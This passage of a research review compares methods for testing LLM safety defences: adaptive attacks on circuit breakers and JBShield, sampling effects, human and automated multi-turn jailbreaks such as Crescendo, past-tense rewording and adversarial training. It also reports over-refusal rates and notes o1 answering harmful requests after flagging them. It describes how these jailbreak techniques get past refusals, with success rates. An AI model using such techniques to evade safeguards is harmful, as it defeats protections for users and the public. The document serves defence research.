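
The new attack on circuit breakers differed from the old ones in at least four ways. The attacker had access to the method section of the defence's paper. It used far more computing power, since the researchers updated a language model's weights during the attack. It received a score after every attempt, based partly on the probabilities the target gave to harmful text, which a user of a hosted chatbot might not see. It also had 32 sessions of five attempts for each behaviour, and the best attempt in each session counted. The jump to 100% reflects all these changes together, and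 the paper does not test them one at a time on circuit breakers.

There is better evidence that attackers benefit from knowing the defence but can often succeed without that knowledge. One of the untrained defences, MELON, runs the model a second time to detect injected instructions. Evolutionary search succeeded against it 76% of the time with no information about MELON and 95% of the time with full details. The human participants didn't know which defence they faced, or whether there was one, yet for each challenge at least one of them succeeded.

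The human result also depends on the number of people trying. On 29 scenarios that both people and the evolutionary search attempted, at least one participant succeeded on each, while a single run of the search succeeded on 69%. Three participants tried every scenario. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two scored below the search.

A larger query budget seems to have mattered less for the search, at least near the upper end. The search was allowed 800 queries per scenario but usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. Nasr and colleagues suspect that several independent runs would help more than one longer run.

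*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of how well an attack fits the defence. JBShield monitors a model's activations and flags suspicious prompts. Its developers had already tested it against a version of GCG modified to evade it, and reported a 0% success rate on Llama 3 8B. Derya and Sunar kept GCG's procedure for swapping tokens but redesigned what it optimises, going through three versions. The third had an average success rate of 46.2% over five configurations, and 53.4% in the best one. Both teams used adaptive attacks, so readers can learn little from the label "adaptive" about how well an attack was adapted.

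### Two defences with the same training data

*The Attacker Moves Second* tests each defence on its own benchmark with its own attack. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) ran a more controlled comparison by training the same five reasoning models in two ways on the same pairs of prompts. Each pair contained a clean prompt and the same request with an attack added or wrapped around it.

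Output training teaches the model to answer the attacked prompt as the original model answered the clean one. Activation training is a representation-level defence. It makes the model's internal state on the attacked prompt match the original model's state on the clean prompt, by minimising

$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big\lVert h_\theta(p_{\text{attacked}})[\ell,t]-h_0(p_{\text{clean}})[\ell,t]\big\rVert^2.$$

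Here $h_\theta$ and $h_0$ are the activations of the model being trained and of the frozen original, $\ell$ indexes the layers, and $t$ indexes the few tokens that end both prompts, just before the model starts to reason.

They first tested prompt injection with fixed templates, then used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against each defended model, with about 19,200 attempts per model. The trained attacker had eight attempts at each test example and needed only one to succeed.

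| Model | Fixed: activation training | Fixed: output training | Adaptive: activation training | Adaptive: output training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.2% | 1.0% | 63.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 2.5% | 59.3% | 94.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.3% | 27.6% | 37.0% | 57.4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 34.2% | 17.8% | 49.5% | 42.6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 2.0% | 3.1% | 96.3% | 98.1% |

On GPT-OSS-20B, output training beat activation training by about 12 points on the fixed templates but did about 20 points worse against the adaptive attacker, where the two 95% intervals don't overlap (28.5% to 46.4% for activation training, 48.0% to 66.3% for output training). On Qwen3-8B, both methods looked nearly perfect on the fixed templates, and the 35-point difference between them appeared only under the adaptive attack.

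The models and training data stayed the same, but the number of tries changed along with the attack, so the attack may not be the only cause of the reversal. The fixed rate is an average over templates, while the adaptive rate counts the best of eight attempts. Neither rate measures usefulness. Under the adaptive attack on GPT-OSS-20B, the output-trained model resisted the injection and completed the user's task at least once in eight attempts on 68.5% of examples, compared with 39.8% for the activation-trained model.

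The adaptive attack wasn't always the harder test. On GPT-OSS-20B with activation training, eight adaptive attempts did no better than the average fixed template. In a separate jailbreak experiment on the output-trained Qwen3-1.7B, fixed templates succeeded on 51% of behaviours, while the adaptive attacker succeeded on 36% with up to 40 attempts per behaviour. The adaptive attacker evidently missed weaknesses that known attacks could exploit. Running both tests and counting a behaviour as broken if either succeeds would catch these weaknesses.

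### Developers who attack their own defences

Shah and colleagues favour activation training, so they were partly testing their own method. The method's best result was on jailbreaks against Qwen3-8B, where the adaptive attacker succeeded on every behaviour against the original model and on none after activation training. They acknowledge that an attacker with access to gradients might still succeed.

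Derya and Sunar also built a replacement for JBShield and attacked it with full knowledge of its design. The best attack succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times the computation. Such an attack is a much stronger test than a list of old jailbreaks. But JBShield's developers had also tested their defence with an adaptive attack, which succeeded 0% of the time, so the 7% figure needs checking by someone who wants to break the new defence.

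A defence's success rate can drop only slightly when attacks adapt to it. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes an untrained defence against prompt injection that held on 94% of a static suite and on 87% of adaptive attacks built by the same researchers. Some defences take too many resources to attack properly. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) re-tests published defences with attacks fitted to each one, and identifies the one defence for which a fitted attack was beyond the budget. Without that disclosure, a low attack success rate for that defence would look like evidence of strength.

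### How many responses to draw

Even with a fixed prompt, the tester has to decide how many responses to sample. In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) ran 250 steps of GCG on 100 HarmBench behaviours, then compared the success rate for one response with the rate of at least one success in 50 responses. The last column below shows the rate expected for 50 responses if every behaviour were equally easy to break and the responses were independent.

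| Model | 1 response | 50 responses | 50 responses, if equally easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 11% | 64% |
| "Deeply aligned" Llama 2 7B | 4% | 52% | 87% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% | over 99.9% |

The second model was trained to resume refusing after it has begun to comply. With one response per behaviour, it and circuit breakers are too close to separate on 100 behaviours, but with 50 responses per behaviour, circuit breakers do far better. Increasing the number of samples alone also reverses the ranking of Gemma and Llama 3.1.

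Circuit breakers held up well against repeated sampling. Drawing fifty responses raised GCG's success rate by only nine percentage points, so extra sampling alone probably doesn't explain the 100% that Nasr and colleagues reached, although they used a different attack and more attempts.

The last column is too high because some behaviours are harder to elicit than others. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this by drawing each behaviour's success probability from a Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For a large number of attempts $N$, the at-least-one rate is then approximately

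$$R_N\approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. A small $\alpha$ means that many behaviours have a success probability close to zero, so the rate climbs slowly. If a tester has already measured the rate at $n$ attempts, the formula simplifies to

$$R_N\approx 1-(1-R_n)\left(\frac nN\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Suppose two defences both fail on 40% of behaviours within 100 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, the predicted failure rate is 76% if $\alpha=0.4$ and 52% if $\alpha=0.1$. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini whose ranking had reversed by the fifteenth attempt.

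An attacker can draw more samples without using more computation overall. One GCG step takes about as much computation as 92 sampled responses, so an attacker who gives up a few steps can draw hundreds of responses. Beyer and colleagues gained up to 37 points this way with total computation held equal. Sampling can also succeed without any optimisation, as in Chouldechova and colleagues' fifty-response experiment. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2. The stricter of their judges, a Qwen3 model, found no successes with one response per request, but found at least one success on half of the requests with 100 responses each.

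Repeated samples are useful only if they differ, which they won't if the prompt stays the same and the model always picks its most probable token. To check for this, *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends dividing the number of distinct responses for each behaviour by the number of draws and reporting the median. A value near 1 means the draws were separate attempts.

### A zero with very little behind it

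Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, report a case in which a zero attack success rate reflected the test more than the defence. They examined four policies for AI agents, such as asking the user to confirm an action or blocking network access. Each policy had zero successful attacks in 130 episodes, which would ordinarily put the upper limit on its failure rate at 2.8%. None of the four is a trained defence, but a trained defence could also have a misleading zero rate.

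After they matched these episodes with undefended ones, only 10 were informative. With no successes in 10, the 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate extends up to $1-0.025^{1/10}$, or 30.8%. The released set-up also didn't enforce the policies, so the agents may simply have noticed the attacks and declined. An attacker could exploit that by making injections harder to notice. Bhatti and Vaddina cut the rate at which GPT-5.4 visibly recognised an injection from 22.6% to 3.0% by choosing among existing templates. They didn't run this attack against the four policies, so nobody knows whether it would succeed there.

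### Unlimited attackers and limited budgets

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), replying to Nasr and colleagues in *Risk Under Pressure*, argue that every current method may fail against attackers with unlimited resources, in which case the test can't rank the methods. The strengthened embedding attack had the same problem. Real attackers have limited resources and will avoid attacks that require more than the result is worth, so a defence can be useful just by increasing the resources an attack needs. *Risk Under Pressure* proposes measuring the computation an attacker needs to succeed on half of the behaviours.

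They applied this to Qwen3-4B before and after reinforcement learning for safety, allowing ten queries on each of 200 HarmBench behaviours. Compute is given in teraFLOPs, or trillions of arithmetic operations.

| Attack | Success rate before | Success rate after | Cost of 50% success before | Cost of 50% success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 36% | 67% | not reached | 189.0 |
| PAIR | 98% | 75% | 31.3 | 44.8 |
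| Templates | 86% | 83% | 21.2 | 24.5 |

The safety training increased the resources needed for PAIR by about 43% and for templates by about 16%, but it made GCG more effective. A fixed budget therefore allows comparison but doesn't produce a single ranking, because the results still depend on the attack. The budget also has to suit the attack. GCG usually runs for hundreds of steps, so its result after ten may reveal little about what an attacker could achieve by running it for longer.

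Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with large resources because they wanted to know whether each defence works at all. They accept that security can rest on how much computation an attack needs, as it does in cryptography, but they don't think a few days on ordinary hardware is enough. Both positions are reasonable, but they suit different claims. Showing that a model is robust requires testing it against the strongest attack anyone can mount, whereas showing that one method is better than another requires attacking both with the same budget, preferably at several budget levels.

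MetaSecAlign fares very differently under the two standards. Among the scenarios where evolutionary search succeeded, the median number of queries to the first success was 14 for the original Llama model and 37 for MetaSecAlign. The training more than doubled this median, but 37 queries is still well within reach of anyone who wants to attack the model.

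## Single-turn automated attacks or conversations with human testers

Most attacks described so far send the model one message and start again if it refuses. A person using a chatbot can reply to the refusal, or begin with a harmless question and build on the answer. In August 2024, Li and colleagues published a test of recent defences against people who could do this. Much of the later work on multi-turn attacks starts from their results or reuses their data.

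### The human study

Li and colleagues tested four defended versions of Llama 3 8B on the same 240 HarmBench behaviours that Zou and colleagues had used. The defences were circuit breakers, Cygnet, latent adversarial training and DeRTa, which trains a model to refuse even when partway through a harmful answer. They left out defences, such as R2D2, that were trained against one particular attack.

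Up to three people attacked each behaviour. Each had 30 minutes, worked through a chat interface and did not know about the others' attempts. The first tester rated their own attempt. If it was only partly successful, a second tester made a new attempt. A reviewer then checked any attempt rated fully successful. If the reviewer rejected it, a third tester tried and a second reviewer checked the result. GPT-4o then judged the approved attempts and could only change successes to failures. The testers were experienced, and most had tested at least three leading language models before those models were released.

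For comparison, the researchers ran six automated single-turn attacks at HarmBench's default settings. Two of these, AutoPrompt and GCG, need access to the model's weights, which the human testers didn't have. The "any of the six" column is an at-least-one rate:

| Defence | AutoDAN | AutoPrompt | GCG | GPTFuzzer | PAIR | Zero-shot | Any of the six | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
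| Circuit breakers | 0.4% | 1.2% | 2.9% | 0.8% | 5.4% | 1.7% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 0.0% | 5.8% | 3.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa | 29.6% | 23.8% | 35.0% | 34.2% | 29.6% | 16.2% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0.0% | not tested | 0.0% | not tested | 0.0% | not tested | 0.0% | 70.4% |

The automated results for Cygnet come from Zou and colleagues' single-turn tests. On the three open defences, human testers outperformed the combined automated attacks by 19.6 points (DeRTa) to 65.4 points (latent adversarial training).

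The automated attacks also showed little difference between circuit breakers and latent adversarial training. They succeeded on 20 and 24 of the 240 behaviours respectively, a difference that could easily be chance. When human testers attacked the same two defences, the success rates differed by 24 percentage points.

The average time for a successful attack ranged from 12.6 minutes against DeRTa to 17.3 minutes against latent adversarial training. Attacks on circuit breakers succeeded least often, but those that did succeed took only 13.9 minutes on average.

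Nobody ran the human test on an undefended Llama 3, so the table shows that all four defences fail often, but not how much protection each added against human testers.

The researchers also had human testers attack a model trained with RMU, the method for removing dangerous knowledge, using 43 open-ended biology questions. The testers recovered the knowledge 25.6 percentage points more often than the six automated attacks combined. They had no technical training in biosecurity and found 30 minutes too short, so the researchers used a different procedure, which took 240 hours of work in total.

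### Cygnet and plain circuit breakers change places

Zou and colleagues tested both Cygnet and plain circuit breakers, and Cygnet did at least as well in all ten of their conditions. Li and colleagues put both models through the same human procedure, and Cygnet did about 19 points worse, plus or minus roughly 9. Because each team tested both models, the change in ranking doesn't depend on comparing Cygnet's automated rate from one team with its human rate from the other.

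If anything, 70.4% is a low estimate for Cygnet. Its public chat page ended a conversation when the model detected harmful content, but the testers used a programming interface that let them continue. Li and colleagues counted only the 169 successes that came before the chat page would have ended the conversation. Including the 17 other behaviours that the testers elicited after that point would raise the rate to 77.5%.

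It's less clear that Cygnet's training was worse, because the team of testers changed over time, though at least six people tested each defence. In an optional survey, one tester contrasted Cygnet with earlier models that had broken down into gibberish, so some of the team had probably practised on a similar defence first.

The survey also suggests an explanation based on how the models behave over several turns. Testers said that once the circuit-breaker model had produced gibberish, the rest of the conversation was useless and they had to go back or restart. One found that Cygnet could carry on after a refusal. A model that can't recover is harder to attack over several turns, but this doesn't help it in a single-turn test. This explanation rests on a handful of voluntary comments, and nobody has tested it.

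### What changed besides the number of turns

Li and colleagues changed much more than the number of turns. Their attackers were people, who could work out how each defence behaved and adjust. Each had up to half an hour, could send any number of messages, and could choose from three settings for the randomness of the model's answers.

The review process also differed, probably to the human testers' disadvantage. A human tester's attack counted as a success only if the tester, a reviewer and GPT-4o all judged it successful, while an automated attack needed only GPT-4o and one reviewer. GPT-4o rejected between 6% and 12% of the human attacks that reviewers had approved. Without the GPT-4o check, the human testers' success rate against circuit breakers would have been about 58%.

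Li and colleagues report that 91.62% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn. This is weaker evidence that the number of turns matters than it appears, because the testers had no reason to limit themselves to one message. A tester whose first attempt failed could try again in the same conversation, and a success would then count as multi-turn. Only one of the seven tactics in the study's classification needs several turns by definition.

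The obvious control would give the same people the same time but make them start a new conversation for every message. The researchers suggest that future work restrict testers to a single turn. They also caution against treating their results as a one-to-one comparison with automated attacks, or as proof that human testing is superior.

Automated multi-turn attacks help separate the effect of human testers from the effect of conversation. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) used Crescendo, in which a language model starts with innocent questions and gradually escalates, drawing on the target's own answers. The attack could take up to ten turns and back up as many as ten times. Across ten harmful goals, with 20 runs planned for each, Crescendo succeeded 54.2% of the time against Llama 3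 with circuit breakers and 64.2% against the original Llama 3.

Automated attacks can break circuit breakers too. Crescendo's success rate is close to the human testers' 51.7%, although the goals and scoring were different. The ten-point gap between the two models is about as large as its margin of error, so these runs are only weak evidence that circuit breakers helped.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, found that circuit breakers gave more protection. They trained their own circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 8B on single-turn data and ran three automated multi-turn attacks against it. Crescendo's success rate fell from 34% to 18%, and the other two attacks' rates fell from 58.5% to 36.5% and from 25% to 5%. Circuit breakers therefore seem to give some protection in conversations, but how much depends heavily on the attack, the goals and the set-up.

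### More turns or more attempts?

A longer conversation gives an attacker more chances. *AutoAdv* (2025) describes an automated attack that succeeded 35% of the time with one turn and 86% with five, and attributes the improvement to feedback and to a gradual wearing down of the model's defences. But five independent single-turn attempts at 35% would succeed at least once

$$1-(1-0.35)^5=88\%$$

of the time. The true figure for repeated attempts would be lower, since some requests are harder than others. Still, the jump from 35% to 86% isn't evidence for wearing down until somebody compares it with five separate attempts.

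*SEMA-Auto* (2026) makes the same objection in general terms. If a conversation counts as a success when any of its $N$ turns succeeds, the fair comparison is with a single-turn attacker who gets $N$ attempts. Alternatively, scoring only the last turn gives both kinds of attacker one attempt.

The size of the search can even affect which multi-turn attack looks best. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five such attacks on 159 HarmBench behaviours, first with their original settings and up to 50 messages, then with a common limit of ten. On Llama 3 8B, the success rate of X-Teaming, which uses several cooperating language models, fell from 76.6% to 45.3%, while Crescendo's fell only from 61.0% to 57.9%. When the researchers also required three judges to agree, Crescendo moved from fourth place to first.

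*MultiBreak* (2026) provides contrary evidence. It allows each attack one attempt and finds that multi-turn prompts succeed more often than single-turn prompts for the same harmful goals, and that the gap grows with the number of turns. In the categories where single-turn prompts did worst, using six turns raised the success rate by up to 44.8 points. However, the single-turn prompts came from a different generator, so differences in prompt quality may explain part of the gap.

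### Replaying conversations without the turns

A better way to isolate turns is to keep the attacker's words and change only how they reach the model. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, did this with the 537 successful conversations that Li and colleagues had released. They packed the human messages from each conversation into one prompt, without the model's replies, in three fixed layouts. They then compared these prompts with the original conversations on four models:

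| Model | Original conversation | Single prompt, three layouts | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2 to 85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2 to 88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2 to 63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8 to 88.8% | 95.9% |

In the last column, the single prompt had three attempts and the conversation had only one, so the comparison isn't fair. In the middle column, the single prompt did better in six of the twelve comparisons and worse in the other six. On average it was ahead by less than two points.

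Conversations still did better than the single prompt in ten of the twelve comparisons when only answers with the maximum harmfulness score were counted. The single prompt has to get everything into one answer, which may leave less room for detail.

This is the closest anyone has come to isolating the effect of multiple turns in the human attacks, and it suggests that once the messages have been written, sending them over several turns isn't essential. But none of the four models was one of the defences from the original study, and a model that starts producing gibberish after one bad answer might respond quite differently to a single prompt than to a conversation.

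Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, kept the turns but removed the early ones. They took automated attacks of up to five turns, replayed only the last $k$ messages in a new conversation and let the target answer afresh. If the full attack had reached a harmfulness score $v$ and the shortened one reached $\tilde v_k$, the effective horizon is

$$H=\min\{k:\tilde v_k\ge v-\epsilon\},$$

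where $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. About half of the messages were enough on average. For 111 successful five-turn attacks, the mean was 51% of the original length. Some short versions may have passed by luck, because each replay is also a new attempt.

Wei and colleagues also gave failed attacks five more turns, restarting each from its best point with either the full history up to there or only the messages needed to reach it. For X-Teaming, restarting with the full history raised the success rate by an average of 10.5 percentage points, while restarting with the shortened history raised it by 17.4. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the newer targets, resisted well at first, but restarts with shortened histories raised the success rate against it from 13.8% to 33.9%. The larger gain from shortened histories suggests that the length of a conversation alone doesn't explain why these attacks succeed.

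Wei and colleagues point out that the removed turns may still have been necessary for finding the later ones. Conversation probably helped in much the same way in the human study, by letting testers learn which wording would work.

Some attacks seem to depend on having multiple turns. *APort Vault* (2026) covers AI agents that authorise payments, and replays attacks in single-turn and multi-turn form. In the category built on forged receipts, unauthorised transfers rose from 1 in 2,184 single-turn attempts to 112 in 2,183 multi-turn attempts. The number of turns made almost no difference in the other categories, so an average over all the attacks would have hidden this rise.

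### How circuit breakers represent a conversation

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a small classifier on the circuit-breaker model's activations at layer 20 to see why Crescendo gets past the model. They used single-turn examples from the circuit breaker set (harmful) and the retain set (harmless). The classifier correctly labelled 99.9% of unseen examples of the same kind.

The researchers then took five successful Crescendo conversations and applied the classifier to the final, harmful answer in each. They kept the answer's text the same but varied how many of the preceding exchanges the model could see. With more history, the classifier generally labelled fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful, and the sharpest drop usually came with the first added exchange. When they replaced the history with a direct request for the same thing, the share of tokens labelled harmful rose considerably.

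Circuit breakers may not work independently of the attack, since the same harmful words can produce different internal states after a harmless-looking conversation.

An attack that succeeds in a longer conversation doesn't necessarily succeed because of the length, since each added exchange also adds content. Bullwinkel and colleagues separated the two in part by putting the whole conversation, including the model's replies, into a single user message. The classifier's results were nearly identical, and the attack generally still worked. The conversation's content therefore mattered much more than its division into turns. Hiding the model's earlier replies made a clear difference in some conversations and little in others.

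The evidence is limited to five conversations, all successful and all from one attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues also acknowledge that the classifier may be detecting some difference other than harmfulness between the training examples and the conversations.

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) complicates the account by concluding that the three multi-turn attacks it studied don't work by hiding harmfulness from the model. The study measured activations in three models without circuit breakers, at the end of the user's message instead of in the answer. Harmful and harmless conversations became easier to tell apart in later turns. Removing the history or merging the conversation into one message generally made them harder to tell apart.

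The two findings can both be true. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their classifier on single-turn examples, while the clearest separation in the later study came from directions learned on multi-turn conversations. A model may represent the harmfulness of a conversation in a form that single-turn training didn't affect. Later messages may also be more explicit, as Husieva and Alvarez suggest. Their results are correlations, so they can't show why an attack succeeds.

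### Training on multi-turn data

If the gap comes from missing content, adding the right content to the training data should narrow it. Lu and colleagues collected harmful answers that a multi-turn attack called ActorAttack had drawn from another model, and added them to the circuit breaker set. They paired each answer with a single-turn request, so the new examples contained no conversations. The results for Llama 3 8B were:

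| Test | No circuit breakers | Single-turn data | With added answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 58.5% | 36.5% | 16.5% |
| RedQueen | 25.0% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| Crescendo | 34.0% | 18.0% | 10.0% |
| Harmless prompts refused (OR-Bench) | 8.0% | 14.3% | 36.0% |

ActorAttack supplied the new answers, so it is no longer a held-out attack. RedQueen, which presents harmful requests as attempts to prevent harm, is a better test. The Crescendo rates are all multiples of two percentage points, which suggests about 50 test cases. With so few cases, a fall from nine successes to five could be due to chance.

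The improvement supports the view that content matters more than turn structure, although the added examples also made the training set larger. Over-refusal rose steeply as a result. Lu and colleagues' own method, X-Boundary, adds borderline harmless examples and a loss that keeps their activations apart from those of refusals. It brought refusals on OR-Bench back down to 8% while protecting almost as well against all three attacks.

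Circuit breakers with the added answers protected a reasoning model, a version of Llama 8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, much less. ActorAttack's success rate fell only from 83.5% to 77.5%. The success rate of direct HarmBench requests also fell only slightly, from 55.4% to 52.8%, so the weakness wasn't specific to conversations.

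## Rewording requests by tense or language

Crescendo conversations sometimes end with a question about how people did something in the past. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that this last step often works by itself. A second language model rewrites the harmful request as a question about the past. The attacker doesn't need access to the target model's weights or have to adapt to its replies.

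### The past-tense test

Andriushchenko and Flammarion released their study in July 2024 and later revised it to add OpenAI's o1 models. They took JailbreakBench's 100 harmful behaviours and had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword each one 20 times. Their results give the share of behaviours for which at least one of the 20 answers was judged harmful. GPT-4 was the main judge, and they checked its verdicts against those of Llama 3 70B and a rule-based judge.

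| Model | Direct (GPT-4 judge) | Past (GPT-4 judge) | Past (Llama judge) | Past (rule) | Future (GPT-4 judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 32% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 61% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 73% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 51% | 68% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 41% | 70% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 66% | 80% | 42% |
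| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% | 79% | 94% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 50% | 77% | 45% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% | 82% | 56% |

All three judges found that the past tense raised the success rate on every model, though they disagreed about how much.

Most of the effect on GPT-4o did not depend on allowing 20 attempts. A single past-tense version succeeded on 57% of behaviours, compared with 1% for the direct request. The other 19 attempts raised the rate to 88%. Success was lower for harassment, disinformation and sexual content, perhaps because the key words in such requests make them easy to recognise in any tense.

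Putting requests in the past tense also reversed the safety ranking of two OpenAI models. GCG suffixes optimised on another model, Vicuna, succeeded on 47% of behaviours against GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% against the newer GPT-4o. Past-tense requests, scored by the same judge (Llama 3 70B), succeeded on 47% against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% against GPT-4o. A tester who used only the GCG suffixes would have concluded that OpenAI had nearly solved the problem of jailbreaks with GPT-4o.

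R2D2 had the highest attack success rate under the GPT-4 judge, despite its adversarial training. Requests that Zou and colleagues translated into other languages succeeded against it only 4.7% of the time, so R2D2 looked very robust to translation but almost defenceless against changes of tense. The two tests used different behaviours and judges, so the wording can't explain the whole gap. Still, PAIR had already exposed a similar weakness in R2D2.

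Llama 3 8B did best, but it was the only model with a system prompt written to encourage refusals. Its 27% therefore isn't a fair basis for comparing its training with that of the other models.

### Is it really the past tense?

Besides changing the verb tense, the rewording turns a command into a question and a request for help into a request for information. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore repeated the test with questions about the future, again with 20 attempts per request. Over the first eight models in the table, the average success rate was 4% for direct requests, 42% for the future tense and 72% for the past tense. More than half of the rise from the direct-request rate therefore also occurs with the future tense, and only the remaining 30 points or so are specific to the past tense.

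The split varies a lot between models. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly all of the effect is specific to the past tense, while on R2D2 almost any rewording into a question seems to work. (The paper's appendix prints the past-tense instructions where the future-tense ones should be. This is probably a copying mistake, since a difference of 53% to 5% on Claude would be very odd if both tests had used the same instructions.)

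Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two explanations but didn't test either. Harmful requests in refusal training data may be about future or hypothetical events more often than past ones, or models may treat a question about history as less harmful than one about plans.

The o1 results are harder to interpret because these models came with an input filter that blocked 78% of direct requests and 27% of past-tense ones on average. The filter partly explains the low rates for direct requests, and some of the jump to 84% and 78% comes from more past-tense requests getting through it. Many of the answers judged harmful were also too general to help an attacker much. Summaries of o1's reasoning sometimes included a warning that a request might be harmful, but the model then answered anyway because the question was historical. Training a model to reason about its policies hadn't closed the gap,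 although it may have made the answers less specific.

### Fine-tuning on one half of the requests

If past-tense requests get through because the training data lacks them, adding some should help. Andriushchenko and Flammarion chose 50 of the 100 behaviours at random and made 394 past-tense versions of them. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer all of these with the same short refusal, then tested it on the other 50 behaviours. They also mixed in ordinary conversations, and varied how many:

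| Past-tense refusals as a share of the training data | Past-tense success on new behaviours | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The first row covers all 100 behaviours, and the others cover the 50 in the test half. A measured rate of zero on 50 behaviours is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%, still far below 74%.

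After fine-tuning on refusals of some past-tense requests, the model refused nearly all of the past-tense test requests, none of which appeared in the fine-tuning data. Its original training had not led it to refuse past-tense versions of requests it refused when asked directly.

Each test item combines a request with a wording, such as the past tense. The usual random split divides the requests, so the same wordings appear in both the training and test sets. It tests whether the model generalises to new requests, which GPT-3.5 evidently does well, but not whether it generalises to new wordings. A developer could hold out more and more requests and still see attack success rates near zero while every past-tense version got through. To detect this failure, testers have to keep some wordings out of training entirely.

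The experiment doesn't rule out that the model learned to refuse any question about the past, which would also give a 0% attack success rate. Over-refusal rose from 3% to 22% at the first setting that stopped the attack, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured it on JailbreakBench's harmless requests, which they didn't reword into the past tense. Refusals of ordinary history questions could be much more common. A later defence by Wu and colleagues guards against this shortcut by wrapping harmless requests in the same disguises as harmful ones. We also don't know whether the fine-tuned model became any safer against the future tense, or whether each new wording would need its own 394 examples.

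### Training risk and population risk

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that failures like this one have a common cause. Let $\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y;\theta)$ be the worst-case loss that adversarial training tries to reduce, for a prompt $x$, a harmful answer $y$ and the most damaging change $\delta$. Developers average this over a training set $\mathcal D$ and get the empirical robust risk. What they want to reduce is the population robust risk, which averages over all the prompts that go with harmful answers in natural language. Calling that distribution $q$, the two are

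$$\mathcal R_{\text{emp}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal D}\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y;\theta),\qquad \mathcal R_{\text{pop}}=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y;\theta)\big].$$

A defence can fail either because the search for $\delta$ misses the worst change near a training prompt or because the training prompts cover too little of $q$. Hu and colleagues think earlier work concentrated on the search and neglected coverage.

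They make a matching distinction between model-specific and data-specific prompts. A model-specific prompt, such as one with a GCG suffix, is unlikely to lead to a harmful answer in natural language but happens to work on one model. A data-specific prompt naturally goes with a harmful answer. Because models are trained on much the same text, a data-specific prompt should work on many of them.

Past-tense questions look data-specific because the same kind of rewording worked on ten models. Transfer between models is only a rough sign of this, though, since the GCG suffixes from Vicuna were model-specific by design and still succeeded on 47% of behaviours against GPT-3.5 Turbo.

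### Distributional adversarial training

To cover more of $q$, Hu and colleagues needed a supply of natural prompts for each harmful answer. They used a diffusion language model, which can fill in a missing part of a text given the rest, instead of only continuing from left to right. Their method, distributional adversarial training, works as follows:

1. They take a harmful behaviour from HarmBench, fix the opening of a compliant answer, and have the diffusion model write 1,000 prompts that could have come before it.
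2. They try these prompts on the model they want to defend and keep the 16 that draw out the most harmful answers. Over 100 behaviours this gives 1,600 prompts.
3. They run continuous adversarial training, starting each embedding attack from one of those prompts.

They also prove a bound. Let $\mathcal R_{\text{diff}}$ be the risk when the diffusion model's distribution of prompts, $p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)$, replaces the natural one. The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of prompts. Assume that the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, and that

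$$\mathbb E_{y}\big[\text{TV}\big(q(\cdot\mid y),\,p_{\text{diff}}(\cdot\mid y)\big)\big]\le\varepsilon.$$

Then

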